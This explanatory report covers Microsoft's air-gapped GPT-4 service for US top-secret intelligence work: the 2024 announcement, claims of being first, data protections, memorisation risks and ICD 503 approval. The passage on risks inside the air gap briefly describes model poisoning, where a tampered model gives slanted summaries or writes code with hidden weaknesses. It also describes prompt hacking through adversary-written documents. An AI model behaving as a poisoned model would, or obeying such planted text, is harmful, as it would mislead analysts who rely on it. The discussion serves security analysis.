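# Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4 for top-secret US intelligence work

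## What Microsoft announced in May 2024

On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4, OpenAI's artificial intelligence model, in a cloud system with no connection to the internet. The system serves US government agencies that work with top-secret information. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technologies, presented the project, and most of the public details come from him. The government did not approve the service for classified work until January 2025, according to the defence technology news site DefenseScoop.

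### Language models and classified files

GPT-4 is a large language model, a system trained on a huge body of human writing to continue a text. This training lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model of this size runs on specialised processors in a data centre, and ordinary users reach it over the internet. Anyone who pastes a document into ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, sends it to computers outside their organisation.

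The rules forbid this with a classified document. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials classify information as "confidential" if they would expect a leak to damage national security, "secret" if they would expect serious damage, and "top secret" if they would expect exceptionally grave damage. People may see such information only if they have been officially found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know it. The order also requires procedures that keep unauthorised people out of any computer system that stores, processes or communicates classified information. A public chatbot cannot meet those conditions. Some parts of the government were wary of such tools even for everyday data. In a memo of 29 September 2023, the US Space Force temporarily barred its members from using any government data in web-based generative AI tools, partly for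 data security reasons, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported.

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents out computing power and storage. On 16 August 2021 it opened a separate branch for top-secret government work, as Microsoft announced in *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* (2021). The branch launched with more than 60 services, in several data-centre regions far apart from one another. Microsoft described these regions as air-gapped, meaning that they connect to the government's classified networks but not to the internet or any less protected network. The infrastructure had by then been authorized under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the rule by which US intelligence organisations assess and approve information systems. GPT-4 was added later and needed its own approval.

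Microsoft offered the model through the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft introduced the service in November 2021 and made it more widely available to businesses in January 2023, according to its *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*. A government version followed in June 2023. Chappell, already in the same role, announced that version too, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft Unveils OpenAI Service for Government Customers* (2023).

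In that first government version, GPT-4 ran in Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud, while an agency's applications and data stayed in Azure Government, a cloud for unclassified government work, according to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*. Each query travelled to the commercial cloud over an encrypted Microsoft network. Microsoft promised that the queries would not remain there and that it would not use government data to train the model. This arrangement could not extend to top-secret files, because an air-gapped cloud has no link for sending queries out, so the model had to run inside it. In October 2023, Microsoft said in *Delivering Cutting-Edge AI Solutions to US Government* that it expected to offer "select national security customers" a preview of the Azure OpenAI Service in its air-gapped classified clouds during the summer of 2024.

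### The announcement

The service arrived slightly ahead of that schedule. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (2024), is the fullest account of it. Manson reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months on the system, including an overhaul of an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Chappell called it a passion project and said that his team had not been sure how to go about it when they started in 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a supercomputer in central Iowa. In a speech quoted by Fortune (2023), a Microsoft executive said that the model "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines". Manson does not say whether this was the machine Microsoft overhauled, or explain what part a computer in Iowa plays in a cloud cut off from the outside.

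The service went live on Thursday 2 May 2024. Bloomberg broke the news the following Tuesday, 7 May, at 9 a.m. Washington time, according to the timestamp on Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Creates Top Secret Generative AI Service for US Spies* (2024). Chappell made the official announcement later that day at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a two-day trade show in Washington. Its organiser was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google head Eric Schmidt launched to make recommendations on American competitiveness in AI. Microsoft was a sponsor, according to SCSP's *Microsoft and Google Join as Sponsors for FirstAI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024). More than 11,000 people had registered, and The Washington Times (2024) listed the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon, all likely customers for the service, among the bodies sending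 speakers.

GZERO Media's *Tinker Tailor Soldier AI* wrongly says the system went live on 9 May. Manson wrote on Tuesday 7 May that it "went live on Thursday", so she must have meant 2 May. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Has a New Offline AI Service Designed for U.S. Spies* (2024) also describes a model deployed "last week". GZERO Media probably counted forward to the next Thursday instead of back.

Chappell came to Microsoft from defence research. He is an electrical engineer and a former professor at Purdue University, where he worked on radio-frequency components. He then managed programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology. In June 2014 he became director of its Microsystems Technology Office, which develops electronic and photonic components. According to DARPA, his priorities there included circuit designs for machine learning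 and ways for the military to buy advanced electronics it could trust. He therefore knew the customer well, but he spoke about the new service as a representative of the company selling it.

He gave at least two interviews about it, one to Manson before the official announcement and one at the expo, which is the basis of DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Between them, the two articles contain these claims:

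| Claim | Speaker | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the key elements that support it run in an air-gapped cloud, isolated from the internet | Chappell | Manson |
| The network is open only to the US government | Chappell | Manson |
| The model is static: it can read files but does not learn from them | Manson's wording; Chappell gave the reason, to keep the model "clean" | Manson |
| About 10,000 people could in theory have access | Chappell | Manson |
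| The service is live, answers questions and will write code | Chappell | Manson |
| Agencies can fine-tune the model, add their own data and build their own workflows | Chappell | DefenseScoop |
| No major language model had run fully separated from the internet before | An unnamed senior Microsoft executive | Manson |

The figure of 10,000 is an estimate of how many people could access the service, and Chappell gave no number of actual users. There may have been few or none outside the testing at that stage, since the intelligence community still had to test and accredit the system. Chappell declined to predict when that would be done, telling DefenseScoop that "the government has a say". The claim about fine-tuning also needs care, because fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, while a static model's weights stay fixed during use.

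"We're swimming in data," Chappell told DefenseScoop. His examples included geospatial data, proposals, human resources and other office paperwork, but he did not describe a specific intelligence task that the agencies would use the model for.

Nobody in government confirmed Microsoft's account at the time. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence organisations, did not immediately respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg or Gizmodo. Intelligence agencies usually don't discuss their computer systems, so their silence is no evidence against Microsoft's account, but it left the company as the only source. Microsoft's claims about security were also less credible than usual that spring, because the Department of Homeland Security had just published a severe review of its security practices after intruders obtained senior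 officials' emails. Gizmodo quoted the review's finding that the company's security culture "requires an overhaul".

The early coverage also differs on whom the service was for. Manson wrote about intelligence agencies, while DefenseScoop named the Department of Defense and did not mention intelligence agencies. Both were right. When Microsoft opened the top-secret cloud in 2021, it said its government clouds served the intelligence community, the Defense Department and civilian federal agencies. The first two overlap because several of the 18 intelligence organisations, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department.

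### Was it the first?

The most widely repeated claim was that no major language model had run fully apart from the internet before. Manson attributed it to an unnamed "senior executive" at Microsoft. GZERO Media dropped the word "major" and cited Bloomberg without mentioning that the claim came from a Microsoft executive. Gizmodo added that this appeared to be the first AI model of any kind built specifically for classified work.

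Manson quotes Chappell by name making a more modest claim: "This is the first time we've ever had an isolated version". "We" most naturally means Microsoft, perhaps together with OpenAI. At the expo, he said that the capability Microsoft offered on the unclassified side was now in the top-secret environment "for the very first time". Both statements concern Microsoft's own products and fit what the company had published earlier, since its 2023 service for government still sent every query to the commercial cloud.

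Models that people can download cast doubt on the executive's broader claim. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers, and within days an unofficial download link was circulating. Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described in March 2023 how hackers around the world were learning to run "a GPT-3 class model on your own hardware". GPT-3 was OpenAI's previous generation of model. A Bulgarian developer, Georgi Gerganov, wrote software called llama.cpp to make LLaMA practical on a personal laptop. Once the weights are on the laptop's disk, the model needs no network, so thousands of people could run a language model fully separated from the internet more than a year before Microsoft's announcement by switching off the wireless connection. The executive could answer that LLaMA was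 weaker than GPT-4 and so not "major", but the claim would then depend on a word that nobody defined.

Scale AI, which began by labelling data for training AI systems, had a rival claim. It sells the armed forces a chatbot called Donovan, which summarises intelligence and is supposed to help commanders decide faster. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023) described Scale as the first AI company with a large language model on a classified network, following a May 2023 deal with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. By that October, military units and students at the Marine Corps University were testing Donovan. The article did not name the model behind the chatbot or give the network's classification level, which may well have been secret rather than top secret. But US classified networks are separate from the public internet by design, so if the account is right, a commercial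 language model was working on such a network a year before GPT-4 was.

The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, is a less useful comparison. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, it can process classified data on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, and its developers first deployed it in the spring of 2024. Microsoft's launch was that same season, so the date is too vague to show which came first.

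In its October 2023 roadmap, Microsoft promised customers in classified environments access to open-source tools through Azure Machine Learning, its service for building and running models, "as early as the first quarter" of 2024. The same post listed Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, as an open-source language model already available in the unclassified government cloud. If Microsoft had kept to that timetable, it could have had a smaller language model running in an isolated cloud some weeks before GPT-4 arrived. It probably did not, at least at the top-secret level, because DefenseScoop listed Azure Machine Learning among the tools that agencies gained there only in January 2025.

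The executive's claim is therefore false if it covers language models in general, and Scale's deployment makes it doubtful even for commercial models on government networks. Chappell's version is more plausible. None of these earlier cases involved a model of GPT-4's standing in a top-secret cloud before May 2024, and Microsoft was quite likely the first to deploy one there, though an agency with its own secret system would have had no reason to correct the record. Later in 2024, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, made a deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business that put its Claude model on the Defense Department's classified networks, and until a recent dispute Claude was one of the few language models approved for them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

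## What isolation and a static model protect against, and what they do not

Microsoft argues that secrets cannot leak through the model because outsiders cannot reach an isolated network and a static model does not learn from users' questions. Chappell told Manson that nobody would want the model to learn from those questions "and then somehow reveal that information". Both premises mostly hold, but they support Microsoft's conclusion only when people just type a question or paste in a document. An agency that connects the model to its files, or trains it further, needs other protections.

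### What the air gap blocks

Hackers usually attack a cloud service over the internet, by exploiting a flaw in its software or logging in with a stolen password. If Microsoft describes Azure Government Top Secret correctly, neither method works from outside, because nothing sent over the internet can reach it. Isolation also limits the damage if the model reveals sensitive information, since only people on the government's classified networks can question it.

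The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that officials told reporters in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified system. The CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used it to analyse open-source data, which is public or for sale. CIA and ODNI officials said that classified systems were unaffected, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that open-source systems are difficult to protect because their work requires a connection to the public internet. The top-secret cloud does not need that connection.

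People and files still cross the air gap. Anyone with access could misuse the service. Engineers have to bring in software from outside, including the model itself. Agencies also load the intelligence they have collected, and foreign adversaries wrote some of it.

### What "static" means

When someone sends a question to a language model, the software converts the text into numbers and uses the model's weights to predict the next word or part of a word. It adds this prediction to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process. A chatbot appears to remember what a user said earlier because the software sends the previous conversation back to the model with each new message.

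Much of the coverage treated the fact that the model does not learn from users' input as a special feature of the intelligence version. Quartz wrote that "most AI models learn from files uploaded into them" and that this one would not. Manson's article can be read the same way, because it contrasts the static model with ordinary ones that "rely on cloud services to learn and infer patterns from data". The University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* excerpts an interview in which even a computer scientist, James Purtilo, said that "as typically configured, these models learn from prompting over time".

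ChatGPT's weights also stay fixed while it answers. But a company that runs a public chatbot can save the conversations and use them to train a later version, so a secret typed into the chatbot could end up in that version's weights months later. Microsoft had already ruled this out for business customers of its ordinary Azure cloud. In its public documentation, Microsoft calls the models "stateless", meaning that they store no prompts or outputs, and promises not to use either to train or improve the base models.

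GPT-4 was just as static in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Intelligence agencies gained a copy running where no outside company could collect their questions. Being static is also a drawback, because the model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. In *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, two British specialists, Adam C and Carter (2024), called a way to update models with live information "a fundamental requirement" for intelligence work. Without one, an agency has to supply newer material itself.

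### Microsoft's promises about data

When the government approved the service in January 2025, Microsoft set out what would happen to agencies' data. According to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), prompts and other customer data stay within the boundary of Azure Government Top Secret. Microsoft promised that prompts, outputs and training data would:

- not be available to other customers
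- not be available to OpenAI or used to train other models
- not be used to improve any product of Microsoft or a third party
- not be used to fine-tune a customer's model unless the customer chose to do so

Microsoft introduced the list with the phrase "just as customers operating in any Azure environment", and its documentation for the commercial cloud contains nearly the same promises, so the top-secret service came with the company's standard terms. Commercial customers have to trust Microsoft not to pass their data to OpenAI. Isolation makes that promise easier to believe, because the top-secret cloud should have no connection over which to pass the data.

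The promises leave two gaps. The first is that they only protect customers from one another. A customer here is an agency or an authorized partner such as a contractor, so the promises don't limit what one analyst can learn from the work of another at the same agency.

The other gap is that an application built on a stateless model can still save a lot of data. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains that the base models store nothing, but some optional features store uploaded files, conversation histories and pairs of questions and answers. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can use those saved pairs to fine-tune a model. An agency with this feature could train a model on its own analysts' questions, which Chappell said nobody would want.

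In the ordinary cloud, Microsoft also watches for abuse. It may store a sample of flagged prompts and outputs for employees to review, although customers can apply to be exempt. The January 2025 post does not say whether anything similar happens in the top-secret cloud.

### One secret report, three ways of using it

Suppose an analyst has a secret report about an informant in a foreign ministry. A colleague has a top-secret clearance but isn't allowed to see this report. The analyst gives the report to the model, and a week later the colleague asks the model what the agency knows about that ministry.

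If the analyst pasted the report into a prompt, the model keeps no trace of it, because processing a prompt does not change the model's weights. When the colleague asks a question a week later, the model receives only that question. It might invent an informant, but it cannot reveal the real one. Chappell described this case, and his argument holds unless the application saved the analyst's conversation somewhere the colleague could open it.

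With **grounding**, by contrast, the agency connects the model to a store of documents that includes the report. For each question, the service searches the store and adds the relevant passages to the prompt it sends to the model. If the search covers the whole store regardless of who is asking, the colleague's question retrieves the report and the model summarises it. The secret then reaches someone who should not have it, even though the model is static and the network is isolated.

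The remedy is to check the colleague's permissions before the search, so that the report never enters the prompt. Microsoft (2024) told business customers that their existing permissions would continue to determine which data each user saw. This protection depends on the agency having set those permissions correctly.

Telling the model to keep the report from certain people would be a poor substitute. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which examines whether language models can follow access rules, cites an earlier test in which even GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, struggled when several rules interacted.

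With **fine-tuning**, the agency trains the model further on a collection of reports that includes this one, and some of the report's contents may end up in the model's weights. When the colleague asks about the ministry, withholding the report may not protect the secret, because the model can answer from its weights. Whether it would repeat the secret depends on the model and the training.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this risk on four small models. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, some once and others up to 50 times. They gave each model the text just before an address or number and checked whether it supplied the rest. Two models reproduced at least half of the items that had appeared ten times. A third reached that level only at 50 repetitions. The fourth, which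 Google had built with privacy protection from the start, did not reach it even at 50.

The researchers also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can shift the weights and adds random noise. They then recovered nothing from any of the four models, though some lost more usefulness than others. An informant's code name might well appear in dozens of reports, so repetition is a realistic worry for an intelligence agency.

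Repetition only partly explains what models memorize. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records to write follow-up plans. Patients' names were irrelevant to this task, but the models memorized some anyway. One model with 3 billion weights produced 558 different names from the records before fine-tuning, presumably because many names are common, and 1,236 afterwards. How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it appeared in the output. The two studies' results probably differ because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the planted items, while the hospital names were only background to the task.

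Neither study settles how GPT-4 would behave. GPT-4 is almost certainly far larger than any model in either study, and Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage in models of 8 to 12 billion weights. An agency still has reason to assume that a fine-tuned model may repeat anything in its training data, and to limit its use to people cleared for all of that data. It could also train separate add-ons to the model for groups with different permissions, an approach noted in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). According to the same paper, cleanly separating restricted knowledge from general ability within one set of weights is nearly impossible.

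Bloomberg called the model static, while Chappell told DefenseScoop that agencies "can fine tune it". Both statements can be true, because fine-tuning produces a new version that stays static while people use it. But Chappell's assurance that the government can keep its model "clean" applies only to a version that nobody has fine-tuned on secrets.

### Risks inside the gap

Agencies divide sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed in, so a top-secret clearance does not give someone access to every top-secret file. Purtilo worried that a shared model could leak information between compartments by using one user's work to answer another. He was wrong to think the model would do this by learning from prompts, but a shared document store or a fine-tuned model could cause the same kind of leak.

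In an Associated Press interview published as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, also named the constraints on "information compartmentalization and how systems are built" among the biggest challenges of adapting generative AI. He added that agencies often keep data apart for legal rather than security reasons. An air gap cannot help maintain that separation, because all the data is already on the protected side.

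Someone could also tamper with a model before it enters the isolated cloud. The White House was concerned that adversaries might infiltrate and "poison" models that US agencies adopt, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Poisoning means corrupting a model's training so that it misbehaves, perhaps only on certain subjects. Isolation would stop a poisoned model from sending files to a foreign server, but not from giving an analyst a slanted summary or writing code with a hidden weakness. Because its weights are fixed, the fault would remain until somebody replaced the model. Nothing public suggests that anyone tampered with Microsoft's copy of GPT-4.

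An adversary could also reach the model through documents. Adam C and Carter warned of "prompt hacking", in which someone words a text to trick a model into giving false or malicious answers. Intelligence agencies collect papers and messages from people who want to deceive them, and the agencies themselves would bring any text worded this way across the air gap.

John Beieler, who led AI work at ODNI, told Bajak that no developer could delete a single piece of information from a language model with "a robust empirical guarantee of that forgetting". Deletion is difficult because training spreads what the model learns across a vast number of weights, rather than storing each record in a known place as a database does. Beieler was particularly concerned about private information on Americans that models might have absorbed.

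Later research supports him. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data, and judges this computationally infeasible for large models. Other methods need less computation, but they can leave traces of the data that carefully chosen questions can draw out. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), still lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

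How much this matters depends on how the information got in. If the secret report was in a document store, the agency can delete the file. If the agency fine-tuned a model on the report, it can discard that version and fine-tune the original model again without it, which takes time and money but works. Information that GPT-4 absorbed during OpenAI's own training is harder to remove, because an agency cannot repeat that training. Beieler feared deploying a model and finding out two or three years later that it held information or behaved in ways that nobody had anticipated.

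### Whether the answers can be trusted

A perfectly isolated model can still be wrong. Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent answers that are false or invented. They build an answer from likely continuations, and an invented citation can be as likely as a real one. Tech.co's *Microsoft Releases an Internet-Free AI Model For Spies* raised this doubt about GPT-4 when the service launched. The article is careless in other respects, since it claimed that the CIA had scrapped its own chatbot, which thousands of analysts were using at the time, according to Bajak.

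Mulchandani said, partly as praise, that such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". In the Associated Press interview, he compared a hallucinating model to a friend at a bar whose odd remark prompts an original idea. He recommended the models for creative work, but not yet for precise mathematics or designing an aeroplane, where "close enough" is not acceptable.

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, called the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best" in a CIA journal two months before the launch (*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He accepted that a model could take over routine summaries if people checked them. His main objection was that intelligence work differs from the tasks these models do well. An analyst's evidence is incomplete and contradictory, and rivals have planted some of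 it. The important questions are often about what a particular foreign leader intends, and he thought no amount of data would answer them.

Linda Weissgold, who had retired as the CIA's deputy director of analysis the year before, told Bajak that no president would accept an intelligence judgment on the grounds that "the black box just told me so", though she expected war-gaming to be the technology's "killer app". William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, compared it to many earlier supposed "miracle weapons" that had fallen short, including the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and the Star Wars missile defence programme. He also warned of unlawful surveillance and civilian deaths. A secure network does not reduce those dangers, because they depend on what agencies do with a model's answers.

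Some coverage contrasted the launch with the views of Adam C (his full name is not public), the chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He had spoken about language models in general at the Alan Turing Institute in April 2024, before Microsoft's announcement. According to The Stack, which got his words from a journalist's posts on X, he called them "a really sketchy technology for analysts who have a profound obligation to be right". He also said that whenever people got excited about models reasoning, it turned out to be memorisation, and that he knew of no counterexamples.

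Adam C's claim that models only memorise has not held up. In 2026 AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they cannot have copied the answers from their training text. Models also memorise on a large scale. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT caused it to reproduce parts of New York Times articles from its earlier training. Adam C's concern about analysts' obligation to be right still applies, because a model that can reason may still invent a source. In their January 2024 article, he and Carter had been milder, comparing a model that drafts reports to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and heavy revision.

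US officials gave critics much the same answer. Mulchandani said that "the human analyst has primacy" and that the CIA did not want computers to do its experts' jobs. Models would summarise and suggest ideas, while analysts would still have to show where their information came from and how they reached their conclusions. This answers much of Brown's objection, since a person would still judge whether a source was lying.

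Human review works only if analysts keep checking the model's answers, and Brown cited a study in which people using a high-quality AI tool grew careless and deferred to it. Analysts also need sources to check the answers against. An application can show them the relevant passages when the model answers from retrieved documents, but there may be none to show when a fine-tuned model answers from its weights.

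## Deployed and accredited: how the service was approved for top-secret work

Microsoft can install a system in a classified cloud before the government authorizes anyone to use it with classified information, and an authorized system may still have few users. Coverage of the GPT-4 service often did not distinguish between these stages. In May 2024 the model was installed and running, but only for testing by the Defense Department, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use in Microsoft's Azure*. Microsoft announced the authorization eight months later. It has published very little about who uses the service.

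The top-secret cloud itself had gone through the same stages. When Microsoft first announced it, the data-centre regions were complete but the company was still working with the government on accreditation, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to offer top-secret cloud platform for classified data*.

### How ICD 503 works

Intelligence Community Directive 503 now uses "authorization" for what was once called "accreditation." ODNI dropped the older term in the directive's 2015 version, *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, which was in force when GPT-4 went live. On 25 October 2024, ODNI replaced that version with *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, which governs every authorization made after that date. Microsoft has not said when the government approved its service, but the new version probably applied.

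Under both versions, an authorizing official makes the decision. The head of each intelligence agency designates one or more of these officials, and the role normally goes to the agency's chief information officer. The official must be a government employee and appoints a separate security assessor to examine the system. Officials can delegate decisions about less sensitive systems, but not about one whose breach could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. A cloud holding top-secret files almost certainly falls into that category.

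The assessor examines the system's technical defences and how the agency manages and operates it. The 2024 version added a privacy assessment and an instruction to treat supplier risk as part of security risk. It also requires "Zero Trust" security, which means checking users continuously instead of trusting anyone already inside the network, so an air gap alone does not meet the requirements.

ODNI defines authorization as a decision to accept a defined level of risk from running a particular system at a particular level of security in a specific environment. The official weighs security against the agency's mission, the budget, the schedule, civil liberties and other concerns. According to the 2015 version, this is because very high security can be extremely expensive and "may unacceptably impede essential operations". The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions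 or refuse, and must give reasons in writing. An official who accepts a component with high remaining risk, in a system where a breach would be severe, must notify the intelligence community's chief information officer.

One agency's approval does not automatically bind another. In the 2015 version of its directive, ODNI told agencies to accept each other's security assessments without repeating the tests, except where a new setting changed the configuration. An official at each agency still decided whether to authorize the system there. In the looser 2024 version, ODNI asks agencies to accept other assessments "to the maximum extent practical" and lets an official order more tests. The directive is firmer about allies, requiring US agencies to accept the decisions of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom about their own systems for handling American intelligence.

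Agencies' systems are connected, so when one agency accepts a risk, the others in effect accept it too. If an official thinks another agency's decision creates an unacceptable risk, the intelligence community's chief information officer mediates. That officer also normally decides whether to authorize services shared across the whole community. Microsoft has not said whether that officer or a single agency approved its service, so it is unclear how many agencies the approval covered at first.

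### The approvals of 2025

Chappell had declined to predict when accreditation would come. On 16 January 2025, 259 days after the service went live, Microsoft announced that 26 more products in its top-secret cloud had been authorized under ICD 503, including the Azure OpenAI Service and Azure Machine Learning. Microsoft did not say which agency authorized them or when, so the wait may have been shorter than 259 days.

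The announcement named GPT-4o as an example of the models available and did not mention the original GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, six days after Microsoft's earlier announcement about GPT-4. Microsoft must therefore have added the newer model to the isolated cloud while the service was waiting for approval, or soon afterwards. It is unclear whether the authorization also covered the original GPT-4.

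The intelligence community had no general directive on artificial intelligence when Microsoft announced the approval. ICD 505, its directive on the subject, is dated the next day, 17 January 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. ICD 503 covers all kinds of information systems and has no special test for language models.

The service was approved for top-secret data before it was approved for secret data. Douglas Phillips, the Microsoft executive who had announced the January authorization, described the sequence in April in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). He wrote that the service was approved for sensitive unclassified work in September 2024, then for top-secret work, and in early February 2025 for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data. DefenseScoop dates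 part of the unclassified approval to August.

Impact levels are the Defense Department's scale for cloud services. The highest, Level 6, covers information classified up to secret, while top-secret intelligence work comes under ICD 503. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, granted the OpenAI service Level 6 approval, as Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* reported. Microsoft's secret cloud already had provisional authorization at that level, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*, but the OpenAI service needed separate approval.

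Microsoft announced the Level 6 approval on 16 April 2025, more than two months after the decision. The January announcement could also have come some time after the government's decision, although Microsoft referred to "today's authorizations".

One widely available account gets the timing of the top-secret approval wrong. In July 2024, Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* reported that, according to Microsoft officials, security accreditation "took 18 months". The service had not yet been accredited. In Manson's article, 18 months was the time Microsoft had spent working on the system before accreditation. Eighteen months before May 2024 was November 2022, which fits Chappell's statement that his team started in 2022. Defense One probably mistook the time spent working on the system for the time accreditation took. The length of the review itself is not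 public, and Microsoft could have begun preparing for it well before the model went live.

Agencies could try other commercial language models while Microsoft's service was still in testing. According to Defense One, a growing number of generative AI tools had met the intelligence community's security requirements by the summer of 2024. On 26 June 2024, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that two Claude 3 models were available in the intelligence community's version of Amazon's software marketplace, where agencies can try a product before buying it. A marketplace listing is weak evidence that agencies used the models, but it shows that Microsoft had competition.

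### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The wait for a new model has since become much shorter. Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available in both the secret and top-secret clouds on 15 January 2026, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's release | In the top-secret cloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Live for testing on 2 May 2024 | 415 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Authorization announced on 16 January 2025 | 248 days |
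| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Availability announced on 15 January 2026 | 35 days |

The dates in the table mark slightly different steps. GPT-4's delay of more than 13 months is counted up to when the model was running, before anyone had authorized it for wider use. For GPT-5.2, Microsoft announced availability and wrote that the model would meet government security requirements, but it did not describe a new ICD 503 decision.

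Microsoft credited its government customers, who had asked for faster access and "influenced an accelerated release timeline". Another, simpler explanation is that Microsoft had to build the system for GPT-4, whereas GPT-5.2 went into a cloud that already had an authorized service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft had also announced newer Nvidia processors for its secret and top-secret clouds on 4 December 2025, a week before GPT-5.2 came out. The 35 days are therefore evidence of how quickly Microsoft can now deliver a model, but little evidence of how quickly the government can review an entirely new system.

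Later models may not have kept up that pace. On 9 September 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three versions of GPT-5.6 for Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud, but did not mention the top-secret cloud. Commercial customers had been able to use GPT-5.6 since 9 July, according to Microsoft (2026), so the model took 62 days to reach even the unclassified government cloud, longer than GPT-5.2 took to reach the top-secret one.

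GPT-5.2 is the newest model that Microsoft is publicly known to have placed in the top-secret cloud. Sanfilippo's independent roadmap (2024), in *Azure Government*, still listed it as the recent addition there when he updated the page on 9 August 2026. Microsoft's list of government posts, *Azure Government*, showed no newer top-secret model by 10 September. Commercial customers have since received more new models, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol arriving on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). If nothing has changed, intelligence agencies using this service are working with a model released almost a year ago. But Microsoft could have installed a newer one without announcing it.

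### Who is using it

Microsoft's clearest statement about the service's use came in April 2025, when Phillips called Palantir "one of the early adopters" of the Azure OpenAI Service in the secret and top-secret clouds. Palantir is a contractor whose data-analysis software is common in defence and intelligence work. Phillips did not say which agencies were using Palantir's software with the service, or for what.

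Phillips also described a project with Scale AI for the military's Indo-Pacific and European commands. It would summarise large amounts of information and draft operations plans and orders. This is a more specific military use than any Chappell had described, but the contract was newly awarded, and Phillips did not say which classification level or OpenAI model it would involve.

In January 2026, Microsoft said customers had asked for better models, which suggests that some agencies were using the service or at least wanted to. Microsoft did not name any intelligence agency in that account, and it has not published the number of users.

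### What the authorization proves

The January 2025 authorization is good evidence that a government official accepted the security risks of running the service with top-secret data. It is much stronger evidence than Microsoft's statement alone in May 2024, although the public still knows of the decision mainly through Microsoft. ICD 503 requires agencies to share their assessments with one another where appropriate, but the file on this service is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what weaknesses the assessor found or whether the official attached conditions.

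The authorization also does not show that the model's answers are accurate. An ICD 503 assessment covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In the 2015 version, ODNI defined integrity as preventing the improper modification or destruction of information. A model that invents a source while summarising a report leaves the report intact, so an agency would have to test separately for hallucinations.

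A well-documented review of another Microsoft product, GCC High, shows how much an approval can leave out. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. Dudley and Burke (2026) investigated it for the newsroom ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. GCC High is not the top-secret cloud, and it was reviewed under FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking commercial cloud services, instead of ICD 503.

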